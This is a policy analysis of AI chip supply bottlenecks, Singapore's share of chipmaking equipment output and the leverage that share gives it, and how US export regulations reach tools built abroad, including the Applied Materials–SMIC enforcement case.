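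As of late 2025, more than 90 per cent of TSMC's capacity was in Taiwan, and the company starts production of each new node there. Taiwan's share is therefore high whether one counts by company headquarters or by factory location, which is not true of the tool industry.

Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix, the largest, and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. With only three sellers, the index cannot be lower than 3,333. Again, a company's nationality doesn't fully show where production takes place, because Micron uses Taiwan as a core base for its HBM production. TSMC also makes the logic chips at the bottom of some HBM stacks.

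The usual packaging statistics are misleading because they leave out the packaging that foundries do themselves. Among the ten largest contract packagers in 2024, Taiwan's ASE had 44.6 per cent of revenue, the American company Amkor 15.2 per cent and China's JCET 12.0 per cent. By country, Taiwan had 54 per cent and China 28.5 per cent. But TSMC, a foundry, packages many of the leading AI processors with its own CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) method. At the end of 2025 it had seven advanced packaging plants, all in Taiwan. China's large share of ordinary packaging is a poor guide to whether it could package an AI chip.

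### What limits AI chip output in 2026

An AI chip needs a processor, several stacks of HBM and a place on a packaging line, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips can be finished. In a hypothetical example, a foundry makes 10,000 wafers with 30 good processors on each, for a total of 300,000. If each processor needs eight HBM stacks, memory makers must supply 2.4 million. If they can supply only 2 million, packagers can finish 250,000 AI chips, leaving 50,000 processors unused. Another lithography machine might then increase the number of finished chips if it went to a memory fab, but not if it went to the foundry.

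The evidence suggests that 3 nm wafers and memory are the tightest limits in 2026. Tung, citing TrendForce, says 3 nm capacity is scarce because AI chips moved to 3 nm from 4 nm before phone and PC processors had moved to 2 nm, so both compete for the same production lines. Customers cannot switch quickly to Samsung or Intel because they settle most chip designs one to three years ahead. TSMC is adding capacity, and TrendForce expects global 3 nm capacity to exceed 5 nm and 4 nm capacity combined by the end of the year.

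The memory shortage, by contrast, arose because memory makers added little capacity after a slump in 2023, and AI demand then grew faster than they expected. ASML reports that memory prices at the end of 2025 were the highest in at least a decade. Micron plans to raise its HBM capacity from about 55,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 85,000 in 2026. SEMI forecast that sales of tools for DRAM, the type of memory inside HBM, would reach $22.5 billion in 2025 and grow another 15 per cent in 2026, partly because of HBM.

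Packaging was the best-known bottleneck in 2023 and 2024 and now seems less severe, though the evidence is indirect. In 2025, sales of assembly and packaging tools rose by 21 per cent and sales of test equipment by 55 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for wafer-processing tools. Chipmakers were expanding the last stages of production faster than the earlier ones. It is harder to tell whether wafers or HBM limit chip output more at a given moment, because companies don't publish their stocks of unfinished parts.

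Sastry and colleagues call the AI chip supply chain "highly inelastic", meaning that output rises slowly even when buyers offer much more money. The shortages of 2026 fit that description. Higher prices have led chipmakers to order tools, but ASML can build only as many machines as Zeiss can supply optics for, and the fabs then need months to install them.

### New fabs in the United States, Japan and Europe

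TSMC has committed $165 billion to a site in Arizona, where it plans six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. The first fab began volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024, with Apple and Nvidia among its customers. The second should make 3 nm chips from the second half of 2027, and the third will use 2 nm or a later process. This is the largest change so far in where advanced chips are made, since American customers can now get some leading AI processors from a fab in the United States. In mid-2026, however, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona, so processors made there that need CoWoS packaging still have to be sent to Taiwan.

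The new plants in Japan and Germany have so far added little to AI chip supply. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto opened in 2024 and makes chips at 28, 16 and 12 nm for image sensors and cars. A fab in Dresden, due to start production in late 2027, will use similar nodes. TSMC now plans 3 nm production in a second Kumamoto fab, which would matter more for AI chip supply.

TrendForce's projections, which Tung reprints, run to 2030 and again define advanced capacity as 16 nm and finer:

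| Country | Share of advanced capacity, 2021 | Share, 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 68% | 56% |
| United States | 18% | 24% |
| South Korea | 8% | 7% |
| China | 5% | 7% |
| Japan | about 2% | about 2% |

Taiwan would still have more than half, and the projection probably understates its position in the newest nodes. Tung writes that Taiwan will hold about 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 and close to 80 per cent in 2036. He has an interest in that conclusion, but TSMC's building plans are broadly consistent with it.

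Recent tool purchases also show little sign of rapid dispersal. According to SEAJ, North America, Europe and Japan together bought $23.3 billion of tools in 2025, down from $26.4 billion in 2024. Purchases rose 22 per cent in Japan but fell 20 per cent in North America and 41 per cent in Europe. Taiwan's purchases almost doubled, from $16.6 billion to $31.5 billion. A single year's figures can be misleading, because a fab buys most of its tools in a short period after the building is ready. North American purchases were 12 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. Even so, the three regions together bought $6.4 billion of tools in that quarter, compared with $8.8 billion in Taiwan.

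On TrendForce's forecast, foreign companies would also own half of the advanced chipmaking capacity in the United States in 2030. Samsung would have 34 per cent and TSMC 16 per cent, while Intel would have 38 per cent and GlobalFoundries 11 per cent. TSMC's American fabs would have about 4 per cent of the world's advanced capacity. The US government would have legal authority over those fabs, but TSMC would still develop their manufacturing processes in Taiwan, where it employs nearly 7,000 research staff.

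## What does Singapore's fifth of equipment output amount to?

Singapore's government says the country makes a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of its chipmaking equipment, but foreign companies own most of the factories. Any leverage this gives Singapore therefore depends on how large the output really is and who can stop it.

### Where the figures come from

Both shares come from the Economic Development Board, the state agency that recruits foreign investors. On its website, the EDB claims that Singapore produces 10 per cent of the world's chips and "approximately 20 per cent" of chipmaking equipment. It gives no year, unit or method for either number, and the method does not seem to be published elsewhere. Chua and colleagues, who work in Singapore's statistics office, cite an EDB article for the 10 per cent rather than calculating it themselves. An EDB spokesperson gave both shares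 to the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao for its May 2025 feature *Grasping The Trend*. The Taipei Representative Office in Singapore (2024), Taiwan's mission there, writes only that Singapore "reports" them.

The 20 per cent figure is at least four years old. *Singapore* (Hofstede, 2025), a country study from Leiden University, took it from an October 2022 newspaper article, and The Straits Times' *Singapore is now a key player in the global chip industry* (2026) repeated it in December 2026. The market changed a great deal in between. In 2025 alone, world tool sales rose by 15 per cent, while output in Singapore's precision engineering industry, which includes toolmaking, rose by only 3.6 per cent. These growth rates are not strictly comparable, because the first is in dollars and the second is adjusted for price changes, and precision engineering firms make much else besides chip tools. Still,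 the share is unlikely to have stayed at exactly a fifth.

The unit also varies. The EDB elsewhere calls the 20 per cent a "global market share", and The Business Times' *Chips still king of Singapore exports amid non-tech upswing in Asia* (2026) describes it as one in five pieces of equipment. Counting pieces would give the same weight to a cheap machine that attaches wires to chips and a deposition system that costs millions of dollars. The EDB's wording most naturally means a share of output by value, and the rest of this section assumes that meaning.

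The choice of unit matters even more for chips. Hofstede puts Singapore's share of the world's wafer capacity at 5 per cent, half its claimed share of chips. Both can be right, because a wafer holds far more small chips for cars or phone chargers than large processors. By value, the share might be higher than either. Singapore's semiconductor output in 2024 was S$133 billion (about US$100 billion), which would be 16 per cent of that year's world chip sales of roughly US$630 billion. However, the official output total probably counts some chips twice, once as wafers and again after packaging.

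### Checking the fifth against trade data

SEMI put world tool sales at $135.1 billion in 2025, so a fifth would be $27 billion, or about S$35 billion. There appears to be no official dollar figure to compare this with. The EDB's *Monthly Manufacturing Performance* (2026) reports growth rates and places chipmaking equipment under precision engineering, apart from semiconductors, so the S$133 billion of chip output excludes tools. Adding a fifth of the world's tools would raise that total by about a quarter. In Gan (2026), *Written reply to PQ on value of locally produced high-end AI chips*, the trade minister told Parliament that companies do not disclose product-specific data to the government. He was answering a question about AI chips, but if toolmakers also withhold such data, the EDB must be estimating.

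Export statistics are weak evidence that Singapore makes a fifth of the world's chipmaking equipment. According to *Singapur*, a country profile from the Catalan government's trade agency, ACCIÓ, chipmaking machines and their parts made up 4.9 per cent of Singapore's $566.0 billion of exports in 2025. That is $27.7 billion, almost exactly a fifth of world sales of chipmaking equipment. But the customs category also covers machines for making flat-panel displays, and Singapore re-exports many goods made in other countries. The total may include American tools that pass through a Singapore warehouse on their way to Taiwan.

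Singapore's share is smaller in earlier trade data. *Machines and apparatus of a kind used solely or principally*, from the trade-data site OEC, lists Singapore as the fourth-largest exporter in the same category in 2023, with $16.5 billion, behind Japan ($26.2 billion), the Netherlands ($22.2 billion) and the United States ($19.4 billion). Singapore's exports that year were equal to roughly 15 per cent of world tool sales. The increase to $27.7 billion in two years is much larger than the growth of the market, so the two databases may treat re-exports differently.

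The toolmakers' revenue offers another check on the one-fifth figure. Hofstede, citing a 2022 study from Georgetown University, attributes most of Singapore's equipment exports to Applied Materials, KLA and ASM International. Applied and KLA together had 28.6 per cent of the top twenty toolmakers' revenue in 2024, or about $37 billion. A fifth of world tool sales that year was $23 billion. If Applied and KLA had made all of it, tools from Singapore would have brought in more than 60 per cent of their worldwide revenue, including servicing. Other companies also make tools in Singapore, which lowers that share, but probably not below half.

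This is possible, but it seems high for companies with large plants elsewhere. The fifth is easier to believe if it includes parts and modules. A vacuum chamber that a Singapore supplier sells to an American factory counts once in Singapore's output and again in the price of the finished American machine. Singapore's share of finished tools is probably somewhat below a fifth, but still large enough to make it one of the world's main places for building them.

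### The companies and their tools

Most of the leading firms in Singapore make front-end equipment, which processes or inspects wafers. Others make back-end equipment, for packaging and testing.

| Company | Headquarters | Main tools | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching, polishing | Front end, with packaging research |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and metrology | Mostly front end |
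| ASM International | Netherlands | Deposition | Front end |
| Kulicke & Soffa | Singapore, with American origins | Wire bonding | Back end |
| ASMPT | Singapore | Bonding and other packaging tools | Back end |

Applied Materials opened a regional centre in Singapore in 1991 and began making tools there in 2010, four years after KLA. On its regional website, Applied describes the Singapore operation as its largest factory outside the United States. In June 2026 it opened a second site, the $500 million Tampines campus, which more than doubled its advanced cleanroom space in the country and was already producing in volume, according to Applied Materials (2026). The company employs more than 2,500 people in Singapore and expects to add about 1,000. KLA is also building a plant there for some of its most advanced inspection tools.

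Local companies mostly work as suppliers to these firms. The EDB's *Technology Hardware & Equipment in Singapore* counts more than 3,000 precision engineering suppliers, although they serve many industries. They make items such as machined parts and frames, and some assemble whole modules.

Wafer tools appear to make up most of the value. According to the OEC, Singapore was the world's largest net exporter in 2023 in the customs class that covers chip assembly, mask-making and handling machines, but its net exports were only $2.21 billion. That is far below its $16.5 billion in gross exports of wafer tools, though net and gross figures aren't directly comparable. Packaging is nevertheless the part of the business where Singapore does most of its own research. Applied works with A*STAR, the state research agency, on hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips directly without solder. The Straits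 Times reports that Applied has launched more than ten tools developed in Singapore through such partnerships, and that most became global bestsellers.

Demand for AI chips has lifted the whole business. Precision engineering output rose by 32.2 per cent in the year to May 2026 and by 17.7 per cent in the year to July, according to the EDB, which attributed both rises partly to higher production of chipmaking equipment.

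### Mature chips and one kind of memory

Singapore has 25 fabs and 12 packaging and test plants that work for other companies, but it makes none of the processors that train AI models. In the EDB's *Is Singapore losing out on the AI chip boom*, Ang Wee Seng, who heads the local industry association, says no fab in the country has an EUV machine. In 2025 the most advanced process on offer was 22 nm, at a new fab owned by Taiwan's UMC. The other foundries make chips for cars, phones and power supplies. These chips also regulate voltage and manage cooling in AI data centres, but many other countries make them too.

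Memory is the exception, as Micron makes about 98 per cent of its NAND, a flash memory that keeps data when the power is off, in Singapore. In the three months to late May 2026, NAND brought in $9.9 billion, or 24 per cent of Micron's revenue, according to the EDB's *Chip players in Singapore ride AI wave to bump up investments* (2026). AI servers store data in NAND, while their processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the data they are working on. In Singapore, Micron is spending $24 billion on more NAND capacity and another $7 billion on a packaging plant for HBM.

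Singapore once tried to own a leading foundry. It set up Chartered Semiconductor in 1987, the year TSMC was founded, and Chartered at one point ranked third in the world. After years of losses, GlobalFoundries agreed in 2009 to buy it for $1.8 billion and take on $2.2 billion of its debt. Lianhe Zaobao cites a World Trade Organization report that blames a shortage of local chip designers and customers. Since then the government has relied on attracting foreign firms. This has worked well for growth, but head offices abroad make the decisions about products and customers.

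### Applying the four conditions

The four-condition test covers the number of suppliers, substitution time, legal power and cost. The number of suppliers depends on whether one counts companies or places. Few companies can replace Applied or KLA, but Applied builds tools in the United States, Europe, Israel and Taiwan as well as Singapore. A fab that needs an Applied deposition system must deal with Applied, but has much less reason to care which factory the system comes from.

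The time needed to replace Singapore's output is harder to estimate, because toolmakers do not publish which models each factory can make. Applied launched its Singapore expansion plan in 2022 and had the new campus in volume production by June 2026, so a new factory may take up to four years. Moving work to existing factories would be faster, and a rough estimate for most models is several months to two years. Applied could add shifts, ship parts to another site and train staff there, but suppliers would have to follow and customers would want to check that the tools performed identically. Products built only at the Singapore plant would take longest.

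Applied does much of its manufacturing in Singapore, but California remains its centre of design. It has put more than $400 million into its American tool factories over five years, less than the Tampines campus alone cost. Its new research centre in Silicon Valley, however, is due to cost about $5 billion as customer projects begin. If production had to leave Singapore, Applied would keep its drawings, software and customer relationships.

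Singapore can control what leaves its territory through its own export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which its customs officers enforce. It does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group coordinating controls on goods with military uses, and Hofstede notes that it normally joins only sanctions ordered by the UN Security Council. Its 2022 measures against Russia were an exception. Singapore could refuse permission to export a machine from Tampines, but it could not stop Applied from selling the same machine from an American factory. Washington can stop both sales because it has authority over the company and claims authority over many foreign-made tools that use American technology.

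ASMPT is the partial exception, because its head office is in Singapore. It also makes bonding machines for HBM, a fast-growing part of the AI supply chain. But it has rivals in South Korea and the Netherlands, builds machines in several countries and lists its shares in Hong Kong. An order to cut off its customers would probably send them to a competitor.

The fourth condition, cost, matters greatly for a small country. *Singapore's Electronics Cluster and the Impact of the AI Boom* (2026), an article in the trade ministry's Economic Survey of Singapore, puts electronics at 8.0 per cent of the economy's value added in 2025 and semiconductors at 80.2 per cent of electronics. Chips therefore make up about 6.4 per cent of the economy. The industry usually claims nearly 6 per cent of GDP and more than 35,000 jobs. The two shares are close, which suggests that the industry's figure also leaves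 out most toolmaking. Semiconductor output grew by 9.8 per cent in 2025, after adjusting for prices, and was 28.4 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before.

Chua and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the value added by Singapore's chip industry in 2022 came from exports. Imports made up 53.4 per cent of the inputs behind those exports, and the industry relies on over 100 specialised chemicals and materials that often come only from particular countries. This dependence on trade would give other governments many ways to retaliate.

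### Toolmakers, chipmakers and AI developers

Singapore has more influence over the companies that operate there than over their customers. The government controls or regulates the land, electricity, building permits and foreign work passes that toolmakers need. A state body, JTC, runs four industrial parks for chip factories. Hofstede writes that the government uses the firms' reliance on its cooperation and subsidies to make them serve national goals. The benefits include jobs, training and the joint research with A*STAR. The firms' reliance gives Singapore real bargaining power, but other countries offer incentives too, and toolmakers can build their next factory elsewhere. The Tampines campus cost about 2 per cent of what Applied earned in 2024, so the company could afford to abandon it.

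Micron is in a much weaker position. It cannot move nearly all of its NAND production within a few months, since a new fab takes years to build and bring to a good yield. At spring 2026 prices, a complete halt would cost it more than $3 billion of revenue a month. Singapore has the legal power to impose such a halt but lacks a plausible reason to do so, because closing a foreign investor's fabs would frighten every other investor in the country. Micron's customers could also turn to Samsung, SK Hynix and other NAND makers, though at a high price.

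A Singaporean ban on tool exports would affect chipmakers elsewhere, and Chinese fabs are an obvious target. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* puts China's 2023 equipment imports at $42.5 billion and lists Singapore among the four leading sources, with Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Many of the machines from Singapore presumably came from American companies' factories there, so the US government could already order those companies to stop exporting them. Singapore would strengthen an American ban mainly through customs checks and inspections, and it could not keep exports going if the companies obeyed the US government.

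Singapore's equipment output affects AI developers least directly, because they do not buy tools and the processors they want come from Taiwan. Nvidia invoices many sales in Singapore, but most of those chips go elsewhere. Singapore itself came under new American licence rules in November 2026. Like any ban on tools, a halt to Singapore's tool exports would probably take a year or more to affect developers. A disruption to storage supplies would affect them sooner, because AI data centres buy NAND directly. Even then, developers would mostly pay more or wait longer for new servers.

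### How much delay could Singapore cause?

Singapore's leverage is greatest when tool factories everywhere are busy, because nobody can quickly make up for lost output, whereas losing a factory hardly matters when others have spare capacity. One can estimate the difference by taking the EDB's fifth at face value, which makes Singapore's share of 2025 sales worth $2.25 billion a month, and assuming that all of it stops and that factories elsewhere can build any missing tool.

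| Extra output that factories elsewhere can manage | Tools still missing each month | Delayed over six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.25 billion | $13.5 billion |
| 5% | $1.80 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 15% | $0.90 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 25% | none | none |

Factories outside Singapore make four-fifths of the world's tools, so they would need to raise output by a quarter to replace Singapore's share completely. In 2026 they seem unlikely to do that within six months. ASML has more orders than it can fill, and Applied opened the Tampines campus because chipmakers were asking for more machines.

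The damage could be greater than the table suggests, because tools are not interchangeable. A new production line with hundreds of machines may stand idle if it lacks one type of inspection machine. KLA's new plant could therefore matter most, because the company leads in inspection. Memory is also in short supply. The trade ministry's article cites a forecast by Gartner, a research firm, that average NAND prices will rise by 234.1 per cent in 2026. Buyers in that market have little chance of replacing Micron's output.

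Singapore could cause such delays without announcing a ban, by slowing export permits or adding inspections, and officials could reverse these measures. In CNA's *Why Singapore remains a key player in the global semiconductor race*, Ang describes the country's strategy as "being indispensable" and serving as a trusted hub that makes supply chains more resilient. Singapore's dense network of suppliers helps with this, because a toolmaker can move its own staff more easily than it can move several hundred small engineering firms.

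But a delay would leave Singapore with little leverage within a year or two, because toolmakers would shift work to their other factories and the orders might not come back. The first companies to lose sales would be mostly American, so Washington would put pressure on Singapore long before any AI developer ran short of chips. Singapore would also damage the reputation for reliability that brought the factories there. In the EDB's *Singapore to forge global chip partnerships*, Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade, said that other governments' limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools, along with the threat of tariffs, had led some companies to put investment decisions on hold.

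The threat of delay is therefore more useful to Singapore in talks with Washington than against a rival. Its officials can point out that any rule slowing shipments from Singapore also slows Applied's and KLA's deliveries to TSMC, Samsung and Micron. That argument is strongest while tools are scarce and weakens with each equipment factory that opens elsewhere.

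## How does United States law reach tools made abroad?

Washington's power over tools built in Singapore comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Most countries control goods as they leave their own territory. The American regulations also apply to goods after they have left the United States, so a dealer in Singapore who resells an American machine to China may need a US licence.

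A tool can be "subject to" the regulations without needing a licence for every sale. Whether a sale needs one depends on the type of tool, the destination, the customer and what the customer will make with it.

### What brings a foreign-built tool under the rules

The simplest basis for US jurisdiction over a tool is its origin. US export regulations cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). An etcher built in California is still covered after a Taiwanese fab has used it for ten years, and sending it from Taiwan to China counts as a reexport.

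A foreign-made tool can also fall under the regulations because of the American parts inside it. Lawyers call this the de minimis rule, and it depends on a simple fraction:

US share = value of controlled US parts ÷ value of the finished tool

In most cases United States export regulations cover a tool made abroad if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. Controlled parts are, roughly, those that would need a licence if the seller sent them to the same buyer separately.

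The foreign direct product rule can bring a tool under US law even if it has no American parts. It covers certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. The rule applies only to particular combinations of product, destination and customer. In December 2024 BIS extended it to chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with an American tool. It also told exporters to presume that any chip qualifies, because American tools are so common in the world's fabs. Nearly every modern chipmaking machine has chips in its control systems, so nearly every one meets this part of the test. American dominance of etching, deposition and inspection therefore gives the US government a legal basis for controlling exports of machines that American companies did not build.

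The Entity List names foreign companies that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to send them goods that are subject to the regulations. A listing does not by itself extend the regulations to more goods, so a listed fab may still be able to buy a foreign tool that falls outside them. To close that gap for some chipmakers, BIS marks their entries with "Footnote 5", which triggers a special foreign direct product rule. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter to tell it that sales to a certain customer need a licence.

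Finally, some rules apply to "US persons", who include American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. Since October 2022 they have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even when the goods involved are not subject to the regulations. A 2023 revision excused most individuals who work for companies based in the United States or friendly countries, so the restriction mainly affects American companies and Americans employed by Chinese firms. A subsidiary incorporated in Singapore is generally not a US person, even if its parent is.

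### How the equipment rules grew

BIS built up its controls on chipmaking equipment in three stages.

| Date | Main additions for equipment | Main gap that remained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for certain tools and parts used to make advanced chips in China, and limits on US persons | No foreign direct product rule for tools |
| October 2023 | More types of tool, and licences for all countries under a US arms embargo and Macau | Still no foreign direct product rule for tools |
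| December 2024 | Two foreign direct product rules for tools, and no minimum US share for tools that contain an American chip | Exemptions for exporters in 33 countries |

The 2022 rule included foreign direct product rules for AI chips and supercomputers, because factories outside the United States make most of those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop China from buying advanced chips and from making its own. The current definition of an advanced chip includes logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and finer, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM above a set density.

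A year later BIS added more tools that it considered essential to making such chips. A companion rule adjusted the performance thresholds for AI chips and required licences for more destinations, because buyers were getting around the original limits.

By 2024 the main problem was tools made abroad. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that Chinese companies of concern were still buying tools made outside the United States that were produced with American technology or contained chips made with it. The Bureau added two foreign direct product rules, one for the most advanced tools going to any customer in China and another for a much wider range of tools going to companies marked with Footnote 5 on the Entity List.

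BIS also closed a loophole in its memory controls. The old definition of advanced DRAM depended on the width of the chip's features, so a manufacturer could fit in more memory by redesigning or stacking the cells without becoming subject to the controls. BIS replaced that measure with cell area and density, and for the first time restricted HBM sold on its own. Other changes addressed evasion that exporters might encounter, such as the use of an ordinary fab physically connected to an advanced one, or a new customer whose managers also work for a company on the Entity List.

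On the same day, BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List. It applied the special restriction on foreign-made goods to nine of them and to seven existing entries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The restriction began with sixteen entries, and BIS can add more without rewriting the rule.

### Who was exempt

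The December 2024 rule exempts exporters in 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia or Israel. BIS explained that the exempt governments belong to international export control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and have the legal authority to control important tools. Singapore is not a member of Wassenaar, but membership cannot have been the only test, because South Korea is a member and was not exempted.

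Exporters are also exempt from the rule for the most advanced tools if their country puts the same tools on its own control list and applies the same policy to licence applications. Singapore could free the companies on its territory from the American requirement this way, but it would have to refuse the sales itself.

For customers marked with Footnote 5, whether a tool needs a licence depends on where it comes from and, in some countries, on the seller's nationality. The table covers foreign-made tools below the most advanced class. It leaves out sellers with Chinese parent companies, which face separate limits.

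| Shipped from | Seller's ultimate parent | Tools that need a US licence |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 33 exempt countries | Any | None |
| South Korea | Any | One narrow class, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Singapore | Based in an exempt country | The same narrow class |
| Singapore | Based in the United States, Singapore or Taiwan | Almost all chipmaking tools |

This puts Applied's factory in Singapore under stricter American rules than the Singapore factory of ASM International, a Dutch company. The United States is not among the 33 countries, presumably because the list was meant for foreign governments that run their own controls. The two factories could face different requirements when selling to the same fab, although Applied could avoid the Footnote 5 licence requirement by shipping a genuinely foreign-made tool from Germany.

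The exemption leaves the Netherlands and Japan to apply their own controls. The MATCH Act, the equipment bill before Congress in December 2026, is meant to bring allied controls closer to the American ones.

### A tool built in Singapore for a Chinese fab

Suppose an American company builds an etching machine in Singapore with $1 million of controlled American parts and wants to sell it to a Chinese fab for $5 million. The company would have to work through the rules in order.

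1. **Origin.** The company starts building the machine in Singapore, with a frame from a local supplier and pumps from Japan, so the machine is foreign-made. If it had started the machine in Massachusetts and sent it to Singapore for finishing, the machine could still count as American and the next two steps would not matter.
2. **American content.** The US share is $1 million ÷ $5 million, or 20 per cent, which is below the usual limit of 25 per cent. But if the machine is one of the most advanced types and contains even one American chip, the limit is zero and the regulations cover it.
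3. **The foreign direct product rule.** Suppose its only chips come from Taiwan. BIS presumes that an American tool helped to make them. If the machine is one of the most advanced types, the company needs a licence to send it to any fab in China, because Singapore is not exempt.
4. **The customer.** Suppose instead that the machine is an ordinary etcher. If the fab is marked with Footnote 5, the company needs a licence, because its parent is American and it ships from Singapore. If the fab is on the Entity List without the footnote, the listing does not bring this machine under the regulations.
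5. **US persons.** If the fab has no footnote but makes 7 nm chips, the American parent needs a licence to support the sale, for example by sending engineers to install the machine. If the fab makes only 40 nm chips and is not on any list, the sale can go ahead without a licence.

Whether an ordinary etcher made abroad needs an American licence depends almost entirely on the buyer. Most Chinese spending on tools goes to older nodes, so a large part of Singapore's equipment trade with China may need no American licence. The hardest case is an ordinary machine sold to an advanced fab without the footnote. A Singapore subsidiary might try to complete that sale without its parent's help, but few subsidiaries are independent enough to do so safely.

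### Applied Materials and SMIC

Applied Materials provided the main test of how much an overseas subsidiary can change the reach of US law. SMIC, China's largest foundry, bought 180 tools from the company for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. They included ion implanters, whose main modules Applied built in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped directly to SMIC.

In spring 2020 Applied expected new restrictions on some Chinese customers and began planning what it called a "dual-build" process. After receiving an order from SMIC, it would start building the implanter modules in Gloucester, ship them with the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary for further assembly and testing, and then send them to China. On September 25 BIS told Applied that it needed a licence to supply certain items to SMIC. The next day a manager told employees that the company needed to go into "hyper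 drive" on South Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December.

Applied had also sought licences, but it feared that SMIC would not wait for them. The order describes internal warnings that competitors were ready to deliver immediately. Applied stood to lose $112–150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. Between March 2021 and June 2022 it made 54 shipments from South Korea without the required licences. Including two attempted shipments, BIS valued the equipment at about $126 million.

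Applied's trade compliance staff had reasoned that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products, and they gave great weight to the hours of labour spent there. That test comes from customs law, where it helps to decide a product's country of origin, and does not appear in the export regulations. BIS concluded that the machines were still American because Applied had begun making them in the United States and sent nearly all the parts from there. The 25 per cent rule did not apply, since it covers only foreign-made goods.

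In the settlement, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in February 2026, Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300. This was twice the value of the equipment, which Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026) identifies as the legal maximum, and was BIS's second-highest penalty ever. Applied must also complete two audits of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China. BIS imposed a three-year ban on Applied's exports but suspended it unless Applied fails to pay or to complete the audits.

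The fine equalled about 1 per cent of Applied's revenue in the 2022 financial year and came more than three years after the last attempted shipment. It was small compared with the business Applied was trying to keep. The suspended ban is a much stronger threat, because Applied could not operate normally without the right to export from the United States.

Each implanter also needed an enclosure and a factory interface, the part that moves wafers in and out. Suppliers made these in Asia, and Applied shipped them from Singapore to the same SMIC fabs. BIS accepted that neither was subject to the regulations at the time. So it did not treat everything an American company sells through an overseas subsidiary as American, and a machine genuinely built in Singapore would have needed a separate analysis.

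The December 2024 rule has since closed much of that gap for shipments from Singapore. An implanter of the same class, built entirely there by an American company, would now need a licence to be shipped to a fab marked with Footnote 5.

BIS still sometimes relies on letters to companies. The Straits Times' *US orders chip equipment makers to halt some shipments* reported that in April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered toolmakers to halt some shipments to two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. The newspaper's sources believed Applied, Lam Research and KLA were among the recipients. McGuire, who had earlier testified about China's need for foreign servicing, welcomed the letters but warned that they would have no effect unless they covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

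### The suspended rule on affiliates

Another weakness of the Entity List is that it names specific legal entities. A listed company can own an unlisted subsidiary, and an exporter can generally sell to that subsidiary unless it is acting as a front for its parent.

The affiliates rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which it owns at least 50 per cent. Stakes held by several listed companies are added together. Kharon, which sells sanctions research, gives the example of two listed companies that own 35 and 15 per cent of company C. Their combined stake is 50 per cent, so C is restricted. If C owns half of company D, then D is restricted too, although the listed companies' indirect share of D is only 25 per cent.

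The rule is based on ownership rather than control, so a listed company that holds 49 per cent of a fab and appoints its managers would not trigger it automatically. It also does not apply to a listed company's unlisted parent. An exporter that knows a listed company has a stake but cannot find out its size would need a licence before selling. The rule would matter a great deal for tools because a Footnote 5 company's unlisted subsidiaries would also take on its restrictions on foreign-made equipment.

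BIS enforced the affiliates rule for about six weeks. On October 9, 2025, China announced new limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea, China suspended those limits and BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from November 10. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the two suspensions as an exchange. The two governments extended their truce in September 2026, and in November BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the rule's suspension to January 10, 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months.

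As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is suspended but not repealed. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that it will return after the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. BIS presented the rule as a security measure, but the government has bargained with it, which gives China reason to expect that it can bargain over other American controls too.

### Objections and the American reply

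The main legal objection is that a state normally makes rules for its own territory and nationals. A Singapore company that sells a Singapore-built machine to China is neither American nor in the United States. Critics argue that the use of an American tool somewhere in the supply chain should not give the United States authority over that sale.

European governments opposed a similar rule in 1982, when the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community said the measure violated international law. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods anyway, and the administration lifted the ban that November.

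Allies still object when the rules affect them directly. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing of AI chips, amid protests from industry and American partners. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS made legal claims about data centres that had already served Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "contestable".

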